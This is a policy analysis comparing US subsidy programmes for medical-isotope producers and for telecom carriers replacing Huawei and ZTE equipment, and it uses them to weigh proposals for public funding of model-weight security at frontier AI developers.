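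American producers could also lease low-enriched uranium from the Energy Department, which would take responsibility for the spent fuel and some of the waste. The Act, reprinted in the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016), makes producers pay the market price for the uranium and the expected cost of disposal. The department may not barter uranium for disposal or other services, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, The Public Health and Welfare*. Congress therefore subsidised the building of plants but not their fuel or waste disposal, which made the public contribution easier to see.

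Converting a foreign plant directly removed weapons-usable uranium from it. A new American plant reduced the use of such uranium only if it took customers from producers that still used it. As those producers converted, the security argument for American plants weakened, and the main remaining benefit was a more reliable isotope supply. A programme for AI developers could drift in the same way, from stopping theft towards making sure the country has its own frontier models.

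### The American companies

NNSA began sharing costs before the Act. In 2010 it signed agreements with two Wisconsin companies, NorthStar Medical Radioisotopes and SHINE Medical Technologies (Dillon, 2014, *NNSA Adds Funding to Moly-99 Cost-Sharing Agreements With Two Firms*). It paid half the costs, up to $25 million per agreement (WisBusiness, *Dept. of Energy awards millions to two state companies*).

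In 2019 NNSA gave four companies $15 million each, which they had to match dollar for dollar. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Seals Three $15M Mo-99 Production Deals* (2019) named NorthStar, SHINE and Niowave as the first three, and the Department of Energy (2019) announced the fourth award, to Northwest Medical Isotopes, in August. NNSA opened the next round in July 2020 and divided that money less equally.

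| Company | 2019 round | Round opened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| NorthStar | $15 million | $37 million |
| SHINE | $15 million | $35 million |
| Niowave | $15 million | $13 million |
| Northwest Medical Isotopes | $15 million | None |

NNSA chose the recipients of the later round after an independent review of the applicants. NorthStar's total from the agency exceeded $100 million, according to WisBusiness' *NorthStar issued $37 million in cooperative funding agreements*. NorthStar began making molybdenum-99 in 2018 from another form of molybdenum, a method that needs no highly enriched uranium. It later stopped making the isotope.

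SHINE took longer than NorthStar, which OECD's *Barriers to Full-Cost Recovery and Policy Options* describes as the only new entrant to have added capacity to the world's supply. In March 2024, about 14 years after SHINE's first agreement, NNSA intended to help it build and operate a new production plant, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA to help fund Shine Technologies new medical isotope production facility* (2024).

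The matching rule protected taxpayers to some extent, since a company had to risk as much of its own money as it received. But it also favoured companies that could raise money, because a firm that couldn't find investors for its half couldn't use the offer. A matching grant for weight security would also favour established developers over small ones.

### Prices that did not cover costs

The American companies had to compete with reactors that other governments supported. Before the shortages of 2009 and 2010, the prices reactor operators charged for irradiation were too low to sustain the business, and the host countries made up the difference. In 2011 a group of governments working through the NEA agreed on six principles for a more reliable supply. The first, as given in NEA (2020), is that everyone in the supply chain should practise "full-cost recovery, including costs related to capital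 replacement".

Full-cost recovery means that customers pay for everything needed to keep producing, including an eventual new reactor. At a symposium described by the National Academies, Jan Willem Velthuijsen of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers stressed that full-cost recovery is a method of calculating costs and does not set prices. A private company would have to charge more than its full costs to make a profit.

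The reactors' revenue shortfall was small. The OECD put the cost of a typical dose of technetium-99m at about $21 when it left the generator manufacturer, of which irradiation accounted for about $2. Reactors needed to charge 40% more for irradiation, which would have added about $0.80 to the cost of a dose. Payments for a scan ranged from around $45 for the simplest to over $600 for the most complex, so most hospitals could have absorbed the increase.

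The market's structure kept prices low. A reactor is expensive to build and maintain, but irradiating one more batch costs little. The product also decays quickly, so a reactor depends on a nearby processor and has little choice but to accept a poor price. Processors and generator manufacturers compete with each other, and any that raised prices alone could lose customers. Reactors could keep selling below cost because their governments covered the losses.

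Subsidised producers are accused of undercutting others, because a company that has to repay its investors struggles to match a price that a government supports. World Nuclear News' *OECD/NEA highlights challenges facing isotope supply chain* reported a warning, made at the launch of the OECD's study, that commercial companies were struggling to enter the market. NucNet's *Joint declaration calls for global action on Mo-99 security of supply* gives the NEA's view that governments may fund basic research at reactors, but that commercial isotope production should cover its full costs to avoid distorting the market.

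The low prices benefited patients, including those in countries that paid nothing towards the reactors. The United States performs the most technetium scans, while Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and South Africa together have more than 70% of irradiation and processing capacity, so taxpayers in the producing countries were subsidising American medicine. But the low prices also discouraged investment in the spare capacity that everyone needed when a reactor broke down.

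NNSA's grants are hard to reconcile with full-cost recovery. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and lasts 20 years. Ignoring interest, its owner must collect $5 million a year from customers to replace it. If the state has paid half, the owner can recover its own money by charging $2.5 million a year, but it will not have saved enough to build the next plant. Full-cost recovery would require it to charge the full $5 million and set the money aside.

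NNSA could reply that new companies would never get started in competition with subsidised reactors without some help. That is plausible, but each government could use the same reasoning to justify its own subsidy by pointing to the others.

### Whether equal help is neutral

One defence of public money in a competitive market is that helping every producer equally does not distort competition. NNSA came close to equal help in 2019, when it gave four American companies the same amount on the same terms. Among those four, the grants were about as neutral as grants can be, although companies with richer investors still had an advantage.

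The defence is weaker for the market as a whole. Equal grants to four companies put a fifth at a disadvantage. They also favour technetium scans over other scans that can sometimes replace them. If every existing reactor received the same subsidy, none would gain an advantage over the others, but prices would stay too low for an unsubsidised company to enter. Full-cost recovery is supposed to remove this distortion.

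Removing subsidies evenly across countries is also difficult. The OECD considered a plan in which the producing countries would phase out their support together and an independent body would check that they did. If one country ended its support first, its reactor might close even if it was more efficient than a reactor that was still subsidized. But some governments had kept paying despite having committed to full-cost recovery. The reactors also did other work that deserved public funding, which made it hard to tell how much money supported isotopes.

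The last problem would be worse for AI developers. An alarm on a hospital irradiator is clearly a security expense, but a state grant for a new isolated facility where a developer could train its models would add to the developer's computing capacity as well as its security. The state could pay only the extra cost of the security features, but it would have to estimate what an ordinary facility would have cost.

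### Equal grants to unequal developers

Even a grant that pays only for security can benefit some developers more than others. Suppose the state offers Developer D and its richer rival €40 million each towards the €100 million upgrade. D needs the full €40 million to break even on the upgrade, so it ends up no better off than before. The rival would have bought the upgrade anyway, so it gains €40 million.

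A larger grant does not narrow the gap. If the state gives each company the same grant *G* of at least €40 million, D gains *G* − €40 million and the rival gains *G*. The rival always gains €40 million more, because the first €40 million of D's grant only covers the amount by which the upgrade's cost exceeds its value to D. The difference in cash is larger. With grants of €40 million, D has €60 million less to spend on chips than it would have had without the programme, and the rival has €40 million more.

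Giving €40 million to D and nothing to the rival would distort competition less. Both companies would be as well off as before, and D's weights would be safer. But the state would have to rely on each company's account of what it would lose. Equal grants avoid this problem, but they pay the rival for nothing. They are also easier to defend in public than a payment to one company that its competitors cannot get.

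The distortion is less serious in AI than in isotopes for two reasons. First, a one-off security grant does not directly lower the cost of serving another customer, so it gives a developer less reason to cut its prices than a production subsidy would. Second, the sums are smaller relative to the industry. The OECD valued the market for bulk molybdenum-99 at about $230 million, and NorthStar's awards over the years came to more than 40% of that. A grant of €100 million would matter much less to a developer that invests billions in a model, though it could still be decisive for a smaller competitor.

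Equal treatment is harder across borders. Frontier developers sell worldwide, so a government that helped all its own developers equally would still favour them over foreign ones. It could open the programme to foreign companies, but taxpayers might object. An agreement between governments to give equal help would face the same difficulties as the plan to phase out reactor subsidies, with more money and secrecy involved.

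### Making customers pay

Under the principle of full-cost recovery, a developer would instead pay for security itself and pass the cost on to its customers. If D sold €2 billion of access to its models each year, a 5% price rise would cover the €100 million upgrade within a year, provided no customers left. Some might well leave, since they gain little from D's security and could switch to a rival. Companies in the isotope market hesitated over a price increase of less than a dollar per dose for much the same reason.

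The developers could agree to raise their prices together, but competition law generally forbids this. The OECD saw a legal risk even in a plan for reactors and processors to report their revenue and volumes so that an independent body could publish average prices. A government could instead require all developers in its market to meet the same security standard, although this would burden smaller companies more.

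The OECD also considered having the countries that use the isotope fund its production, roughly in proportion to how much they consume. Each country could pay only for the supplies it received. Governments that fear the theft of a foreign developer's weights could likewise share the cost of protecting them. Dividing that cost would be difficult. A country's use of technetium can be measured at least roughly, but there is no comparable measure of how much a future theft would harm it.

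## US payments to telecom carriers for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has also paid private companies to remove a security risk that they had bought themselves. Dozens of smaller American phone and internet carriers used equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Neenan (2026), in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, reports that lawmakers feared espionage because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence services, which the two companies deny. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022), a blog post critical of the ban, objected that nobody had proved the accusations.

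The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law in March 2020. It set up a programme, usually called "rip and replace", under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses carriers for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. A carrier that takes the FCC's money is legally required to finish the replacement, whereas hospitals that accepted free alarms from NNSA made no binding promise to maintain them.

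### From inventory to invoice

The pressure on carriers began in 2019, when the FCC barred them from spending universal service subsidies, which support phone and internet service in rural and other poorly served areas, on equipment from companies it considered a security threat. The Act put a similar ban into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, this ban covers maintenance as well as purchases, so a carrier that kept its Huawei antennas could not use these subsidies to maintain them.

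Carriers that join the programme face stricter rules. Once the FCC approves a carrier's application, the carrier must remove, replace and dispose of all the Huawei and ZTE equipment listed in the application, and it may not buy any more such equipment, even with its own money.

A carrier could join only if it had ten million or fewer customers and had obtained the equipment by 30 June 2020. The only application window so far ran from October 2021 to January 2022. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026), a guide for carriers, applicants had to list their equipment, its location and, where available, its serial numbers. They then estimated the cost of each replacement from a catalogue of average prices or a supplier's quote, and could not add a margin for unforeseen costs.

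A carrier could receive no more than its approved estimate. It submits invoices, and FCC staff and the accounting firm Ernst & Young compare them with catalogue prices and alternative products before the Treasury pays. By 29 May 2026, carriers had submitted 57,743 claims and the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in payments, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). By the agency's own count, less than 0.1% of payments were improper.

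Carriers have one year from their first payment to complete the work, and the FCC can extend this by up to six months if a delay is not their fault. They report on progress every 90 days and on spending twice a year, and they must admit inspectors. A carrier that breaks the rules and does not fix the violation must repay everything it received. Some penalties have been much smaller, such as the $14,000 fine that the FCC proposed in May 2026 against Stealth Communications Services for refusing to let inspectors into two premises.

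### What the invoices leave out

Invoices show what a carrier spent, but not what it would have spent without the programme. If a state reimbursed Developer D in the same way for a €100 million upgrade, auditors could confirm that every price was reasonable and still miss that D would have agreed to the upgrade for €40 million.

Full reimbursement also gives the recipient little reason to bargain with suppliers, which is why the FCC needs its cost catalogue. The FCC can compile one for antennas and routers because many carriers buy them. Only a handful of developers would buy an isolated data centre for frontier models, and each would probably need a different design, so a funder would have few prices to compare.

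### The $3 billion shortfall

The programme's expected cost rose about fivefold in two years. Telecompetitor reported that the original Act budgeted $1 billion and that FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks had warned replacement could cost up to $2 billion. In December 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion, of which the Congressional Research Service says $1.895 billion was for reimbursements. The carriers then estimated a far higher cost.

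| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Budget in the original Act, March 2020 | $1 billion |
| First appropriation, December 2020 | $1.9 billion |
| Total claimed by carriers, early 2022 | $5.6 billion |
| Costs approved by the FCC | $4.98 billion |
| Shortfall | $3.08 billion |
| Extra borrowing that Congress allowed, December 2024 | $3.08 billion |

A likely reason for the overrun is that Congress set the budget before the carriers had listed their equipment and obtained prices. The Energy Department made a similar mistake in Russia when it budgeted for 80 to 100 buildings. Congress had also raised the programme's size limit for carriers from two million customers to ten million, but this probably explains little of the overrun. The first round of money went to carriers with two million or fewer customers and covered only about 39.5% of their approved costs. If it used up nearly all of the $1.9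 billion, those carriers alone had approved costs of more than $4.5 billion.

The shortfall meant a carrier with $10 million in approved costs could count on only $3.95 million. At the same rate, D would receive €39.5 million for its upgrade, just under the €40 million it needs to break even. If the upgrade were voluntary, D would turn the offer down and the public would get no extra security. If D had already promised to complete the upgrade, it would have to pay the rest itself or ask for more time.

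The state must also decide who pays if the cost rises after work has begun. Suppose D accepts a fixed grant of €40 million and the bill then grows from €100 million to €125 million. D must pay the extra €25 million, so a cautious developer would ask for a larger grant at the outset. If the state promises to cover overruns, D has less reason to avoid them. The FCC neither fixes payments completely nor promises to cover every overrun. Carriers can ask it to revise their cost estimates, but it cannot pay a carrier more than that carrier's allocation.

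The FCC borrowed the extra $3.08 billion from the Treasury in March 2025. It repaid the loan in September 2026 after an auction of radio frequencies brought in $3.572 billion (FCC, 2026). The public still paid for the programme, because the government could have spent the auction revenue on something else.

### Why so many carriers were late

Once the program was fully funded, the smaller carriers had a new one-year period, ending 8 May 2026, to finish replacing their equipment. By 15 June, they had certified that the work was complete for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42%. That was up from 21% in the FCC's December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026). The final paperwork was complete for only 12 applications by June.

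On 1 May the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months and said it expected no further extensions to be necessary. It granted four more extensions in June. In September it extended four deadlines that had already passed or were about to, one of them to March 2027. In October it approved another 14 extension requests (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*).

Some delays were beyond anyone's control. One carrier in Alaska had to bring in materials by barge and then helicopter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026), and another company had to relocate a migratory bird's nest. But the most common complaint was about supplies, since companies compete for the same products when a government makes dozens of them replace their networks at once. About 35% of the carriers that reported in spring 2026 had trouble getting replacement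 equipment, and some said that competition had reduced availability.

About 15% of carriers reported labour shortages, which their trade association blamed partly on data centre construction. A programme to build isolated facilities for AI developers would need many of the same skills, and would have to compete for workers with the developers' own expansion.

Checks on public money caused some delays. A few companies said the FCC had held back reimbursements while it audited them. Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* that Eltopia Communications said late payment was preventing a shipment of equipment from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. The Act allows the FCC to pay before a carrier incurs the cost. Advance payment would have helped carriers with little cash, but the government would have had to recover the money if the work never happened. A small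 AI developer could have the same difficulty with reimbursement, while a large one could pay the supplier and wait.

### Excluding the largest carriers

The ten-million-customer limit excludes the three big national wireless carriers. They could presumably afford to replace any listed equipment themselves, so paying them would have added little security. The FCC also counts affiliates' customers, so a large carrier cannot qualify through a small subsidiary.

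When Congress raised the limit, it still gave first priority to carriers with two million or fewer customers, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026). Schools and colleges that run their own broadband came next, then everyone else. The FCC first denied applications from Level 3 Communications, which was in the last group, because the money had run out. It approved them in April 2025 but could cover only 29.79% of the estimated costs. Level 3 has until May 2027 to remove its equipment. This order of priority favoured the carriers most likely to need help, but spyware in a larger network could reach more people.

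A queue based on size would be riskier for AI, because the most capable models cost the most to train and so tend to belong to the richest firms. A revenue limit would avoid spending public money on companies like D's richer rival, which would buy the upgrade anyway. But it could leave the most dangerous weights unprotected if the richest firms also refused the most expensive measures, as they might at SL4 and SL5 because of the disruption. A limit based on customer numbers would work even less well, because a developer's strongest model may be unreleased.

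A government could instead require every developer with a sufficiently capable model to meet the same security standard, but help only smaller developers pay for it. Large developers would object that the state was subsidising their competitors. That objection would be weaker where security costs nearly the same for companies of any size, because that cost would take a larger share of a small company's budget.

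### Paying for replacements but not improvements

The FCC pays for a "comparable" replacement, and the carrier pays for anything better. If a carrier replaces a microwave link with optical fibre, for example, the FCC treats this as an upgrade and pays no more than the price of an equivalent microwave link, which the carrier has to obtain. The FCC pays for employees' time only when they work on the replacement, and it excludes rent, insurance and other ordinary overheads.

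The rule reduces the subsidy but cannot eliminate it. Suppose a set of antennas costs $10 million, lasts ten years and has four years left when the carrier removes it. The carrier loses about $4 million of remaining use, but the programme gives it a new set worth $10 million. The other $6 million pays for equipment the carrier would otherwise have had to buy later. A stricter programme could deduct this amount, but a carrier with no spare cash might then be unable to take part.

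Changes in technology also make "comparable" hard to define. Suppliers may no longer sell equivalents of old equipment, so the FCC lets carriers replace older mobile networks with 4G equipment that is ready for 5G. AI developers would benefit from a similar exception. SL4 requires the weights to be encrypted even while chips use them, and a developer whose chips cannot do this would need new ones, which would probably also be faster.

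To avoid paying for extra computing power, a funder could use the FCC's method and also ask the developer for the price of an ordinary facility with the same capacity. This is harder than pricing a microwave link because the developer may never have planned to build the ordinary facility and gains by understating its price.

### Combining a duty with money

Making removal a condition of payment stops a carrier from accepting new equipment while keeping the old. But the condition is hard to enforce when the payments don't cover the work. For several years the FCC repeatedly extended deadlines because it had not paid carriers enough to finish. It could hardly have insisted, since a small carrier that ran out of money might have cut off its rural customers.

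The FCC became stricter after the program received its full funding. In March 2026, it refused extensions to a school district and to the company WorldCell Solutions (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*, 2026). The school district had blamed a worldwide shortage of memory chips but had not explained how the shortage prevented it from finishing. Both could apply again with better evidence.

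A government that ordered AI developers to reach SL4 but funded only part of the work could face the choice the FCC once faced, between excusing missed deadlines and punishing companies for not doing work it had promised to pay for. It would also need different penalties. The FCC can bar a carrier from universal service subsidies, which is a serious threat to carriers that depend on them. AI developers do not depend on such subsidies, and a rich developer could repay a security grant without much difficulty.

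### When the work is finished

A carrier's work has a clear end point because its application lists the equipment, and an inspector can check that each item is gone, though proving completion can still be difficult. Utah Broadband agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed the equipment it removed, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

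The programme covers only Huawei and ZTE equipment that carriers obtained by June 2020, but the FCC's wider list of risky products has kept growing. By November 2026 it included foreign-made drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). A carrier could therefore complete the programme and still own the types of product that the government now considers an unacceptable risk.

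Weight security has no such list, and attackers improve. A developer that passes a test in March may train a new model by June and copy its weights to another cloud provider. The state could freeze a specification on a set date and pay for specific items, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave a server. Invoices and deadlines would then work much as they do for carriers, but they would confirm only that the developer had installed the equipment.

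Much of the protection for model weights comes from continuing work, such as vetting staff, watching for intruders and hiring outsiders to test the system by attacking it. The FCC's rules exclude normal maintenance and other running costs, so a grant on the same terms would leave the developer to pay for most of this work. A funder could pay for it each year instead, but the subsidy would then have no end date.

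Under the Act, if the FCC takes equipment off its list after a carrier has applied, the carrier can return the money and keep the equipment, or keep the money and finish replacing the equipment. A similar provision in a security grant would suit AI developers well. If a rival published an equally capable model, D could return the money and stop guarding weights that were no longer worth stealing, or keep it and complete the upgrade for its next model.

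## Proposals for public funding of security at American AI developers

The US government has paid phone carriers billions of dollars to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, but as of December 2026 there was no publicly known programme on that scale for protecting model weights. The government mainly offers AI developers testing and advice. The plans for spending large sums come from think tanks and academics and differ on who would own the secured facilities.

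### A security sprint and government-owned data centres

IFP's essay on reaching SL5, part of its Launch Sequence collection of policy proposals, calls for the White House to lead a "national AI security sprint" over two to three years. It was written by people who also helped introduce RAND's security levels. The sprint would aim to develop the tools for protecting AI systems up to SL5 before anyone needs them. The government could later require developers to use the tools, reward them for doing so, or leave the choice to them.

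Much of the sprint is research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would look for ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs have certain properties. Other agencies would help develop chips and servers that resist tampering, and would release some protective technology that the government has so far withheld. Suppliers could build the results into ordinary products, so more than one developer would benefit.

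The data centres would cost far more. IFP judges that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. It proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, then full-scale SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these data centres, and partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories would operate them.

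The pilot sites would run finished models but could not do pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. IFP suggests that developers could move a model there in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. By then the weights would have spent months on less secure servers, and moving them would not help if someone had already stolen a copy.

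State ownership makes the subsidy easier to control. Suppose a secure data centre costs $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power costs $20 billion. If the developers that use the secure one pay enough rent to recover $20 billion, taxpayers pay only the $10 billion for security. Without rent, taxpayers would also be giving the developers $20 billion worth of computing capacity. The government would again have to estimate the price of the ordinary facility, but it could adjust the rent later and let the space to another developer if a tenant left.

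The Institute for Progress (IFP) has also proposed Special Compute Zones, where the government would help companies build very large data centres quickly. Its advice on the government's AI Action Plan (Institute for Progress, 2025) put easier construction of data centres and power supplies first among six areas for action, and addressed the speed and security of construction together. Faster permits cost the Treasury little but can be very valuable to a developer short of computing power. The government could therefore improve security without paying cash by offering them only to developers that meet a certain security level. This would not improve the security of weights that a developer keeps at its older sites.

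### A partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes much further. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies jointly build computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The project would follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and allies help fund in return for access and contracts. The clusters would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would run their physical, cyber and personnel security.

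This is the American proposal closest to foreign aid for weight security, because allied governments would help pay to protect models that American companies had helped build. It also partly addresses the problem of each government waiting for another to pay, since allies would get access to the models if they contributed and might not otherwise. Belfield expects, however, that the US government would make the main decisions and only notify or consult the others, so an ally could pay for security without having a vote on it.

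Belfield ranks a national project first for security, an allied project second and a private one last. For feasibility, the private project ranks first and the allied one last. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Belfield notes that the field has no consensus. Belfield also concedes that the F-35 is a discouraging precedent on cost, because it became notorious for overruns. The partnership could need hundreds of billions of dollars, and security would be only one of its expenses, so outsiders would struggle to tell how much was spent on it.

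### What the experts ranked, and who would profit

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen of them attended a workshop to refine and score possible priorities, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. Public-private partnerships ranked sixth for importance but did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where an online collection of trusted security tools and guidance ranked first.

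In their scoring, the researchers counted cost as overall effort, including the difficulty of coordination, and considered how much others were already doing. The low score could therefore reflect how hard a partnership is to organise, even if each dollar spent on it would buy a lot of security.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from the national security community. If these estimates are right, the case for public money is strongest for SL5, and grants for SL3 risk paying for measures that developers could afford themselves. But developers may not make every upgrade they could. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI and Anthropic had still not clearly passed SL3 in December.

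The agenda argues that companies should not bear "disproportionate costs" for measures that mainly protect national security. It suggests tax incentives, direct funding for shared infrastructure, and government purchases tied to verified security levels. Workshop participants ranked partnerships sixth among the priorities, but experts wrote the detailed sections afterwards and drew partly on their own knowledge, so the ranking does not show that participants supported cost-sharing.

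Some of these authors could profit from their recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded it and own shares. The paper discloses that Irregular could benefit financially and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave this disclosure to independent peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The conflict of interest casts more doubt on the ranking of security-testing specifications as second in cost-effectiveness than on the cost-sharing claim. Economists with no stake in the matter would make a similar claim about any external harm.

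### What Executive Order 14409 offers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The order creates a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

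The scheme for developers is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The developer may receive the government's assessment of the model, and the government must protect the developer's secrets. Developers can also take part in a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

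The order does not fund weight security. Under its only clause on grants, the budget office must check within 30 days whether existing grant programmes have money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". A security software company might qualify as easily as a frontier developer. The whole order is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress would have to provide any new money.

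Early testing helps the government prepare for a model's cyber abilities but does little to stop anyone from stealing the weights. It could add a risk if officials received their own copy of an unreleased model. The order partly addresses this by requiring protection against hackers and insiders.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the scheme favours particular companies. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had discussed the testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role and that its deputy director had not named the participating companies. Not knowing the terms could itself put a smaller developer at a disadvantage.

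A former White House staffer disputes that the scheme is really voluntary, arguing in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it works as an unofficial licensing system. The post cites the administration's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable and its request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. If the government can hold up a release, it already has strong leverage to demand better security without paying for it. But the post also argues that nobody knows which standards developers would have to meet, so developers cannot budget for them.

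### Which kinds of help favour one firm

The proposals include many kinds of help besides cash. How easily each kind can favour one company depends mainly on whether its supply is limited and who decides where it goes. The table starts with the least selective.

| Form of help | Who can use it | What could favour one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and tools | Anyone | Having the staff to apply them |
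| Threat intelligence | Everyone if public, only cleared staff if secret | Earlier or fuller briefings |
| Government attack testing | Firms that the agencies agree to test | A shortage of expert teams |
| Shared facilities | Firms admitted as tenants | Limited space and cheap computing power |
| Tax credits | Firms that spend on security and owe tax | Larger credits for bigger spenders |
| Cash | Firms that officials select | Money freed for other uses |

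Published research is the least selective form of support because one company's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends that federal agencies regularly publish guidance on protecting unreleased models, much as health officials do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

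Agencies can also make some threat intelligence public. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, publicly warned that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract abilities from American frontier models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made sharing threat information and strengthening defences one of five groups of recommendations in a report on Chinese models. But the most useful intelligence may reveal how an agency obtained it, and officials can share that only with people who have security clearances, so a company whose staff get clearances first will have an advantage.

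The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly test attacks on strategically important AI systems, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. Covering five developers would take 20 exercises a year from a limited pool of staff who also monitor foreign targets. The agencies would have to choose which developers to test, and a developer that passed could use the result to win customers.

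Tax credits offer every company the same rate, but they are worth more to companies that spend more and have taxable profits. For the €100 million upgrade, a 40% credit would have the same effect as giving Developer D and its richer rival €40 million each. If the rival spent €500 million on security, it would receive €200 million. A young company with no taxable profit would get nothing unless the government paid out unused credits in cash.

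Cash grants give officials the most freedom, so they are the easiest to misuse in favour of one firm. They are also the easiest to direct to a company that would not otherwise improve its security, if officials can identify one.

### Security cooperation among rivals

Shared facilities could create an antitrust problem. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Cooperation on security does not in itself unreasonably restrain trade, but it can bring rivals together on matters where they are supposed to compete.

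Two developers that train their models in the same secure data centre might compete less. Each could learn from the booking schedule when the other was starting a large training run and how long it would last, and could guess when the other's next model would appear. Each might then feel less pressure to release its own. The two would also have to divide a limited number of chips, and an agreement on chips can easily become an agreement on how much each company produces. The government could reduce these risks by running the data centre itself, allocating the chips and keeping each developer's schedule secret from the other.

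Another danger is that existing tenants could keep out newcomers if they were allowed to decide who joined. This would matter most if defence ministries or banks required SL5 and only one facility provided it. Belfield's partnership could exclude developers more drastically, because chip companies might eventually sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership for a period. Developers outside it could not then train a frontier model. Congress could exempt the project from antitrust law, but that would not reduce the partnership's market power.

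Sharing information about attacks is less of a problem, provided that companies share only what defenders need. A sample of malicious software reveals little about the victim's business, unlike the victim's plans for new data centres. The Cipher Brief supports a sharing centre for AI companies, similar to those in other industries. An independent body could remove commercial details before passing on a warning.

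The hardest case for antitrust law is an agreement among developers to adopt slower, more secure working methods. If all of them joined, none would lose ground to the others, but they would also have agreed to release new products more slowly. If Congress required the same methods by law, developers could adopt them without an agreement.

### The case for making developers pay

OpenAI and Anthropic each have annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, so many people would ask why taxpayers should pay for their security. Gupta writes that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

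A $100 million upgrade would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue less than a day's sales, which average about $137 million. Not all of that revenue is available for security, since frontier developers also spend enormous sums on computing power. But a company that can raise billions to train a model can presumably raise a fraction of that to protect it. By contrast, a $30 billion SL5 data centre would cost the same company 60% of a year's revenue.

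A company that can afford the upgrade may still be unwilling to buy it, so the objection usually comes with a call for mandates. If the state orders D to buy the upgrade, D loses €40 million on balance and everybody else saves an expected €300 million, for a total gain to society of €260 million. If the state instead covers that €40 million, the security and the total gain are the same. The only difference in this simple case is whether D's shareholders or taxpayers bear the €40 million.

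The argument for charging the shareholders is that D created the hazard by training the model and earns money from it. The argument against is that D is the victim of the theft, and governments do not normally expect companies to pay for their own defence against foreign states. The argument against is much stronger for SL5 than for SL3, which mainly protects against criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

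A mandate has the practical advantage that the state need not find out how small a grant D would accept, but the state still has to know that the upgrade is worth buying. If officials chose an upgrade that cost €400 million and saved society only €360 million, a mandate would force D to waste money on it, whereas D could turn down a modest grant.

### RAND's four governance models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by RAND researchers (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares four models for getting developers to adopt better security. It draws on security rules in other American industries and on 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. Grants for developers' security upgrades are not central to any of the four models.

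| Model | Who is covered | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low |

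The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Under government-enforced standards, a new institute would inspect developers and test their defences, and could fine them or suspend their operations. This approach would require a new law from Congress. Under authorisation for federal use, a developer improves its security to win government business, so the government has little leverage over a developer that earns far more from private customers. Industry certification would let developers set practical rules, but it raises an antitrust question because companies on its committee might be able to expel a competitor.

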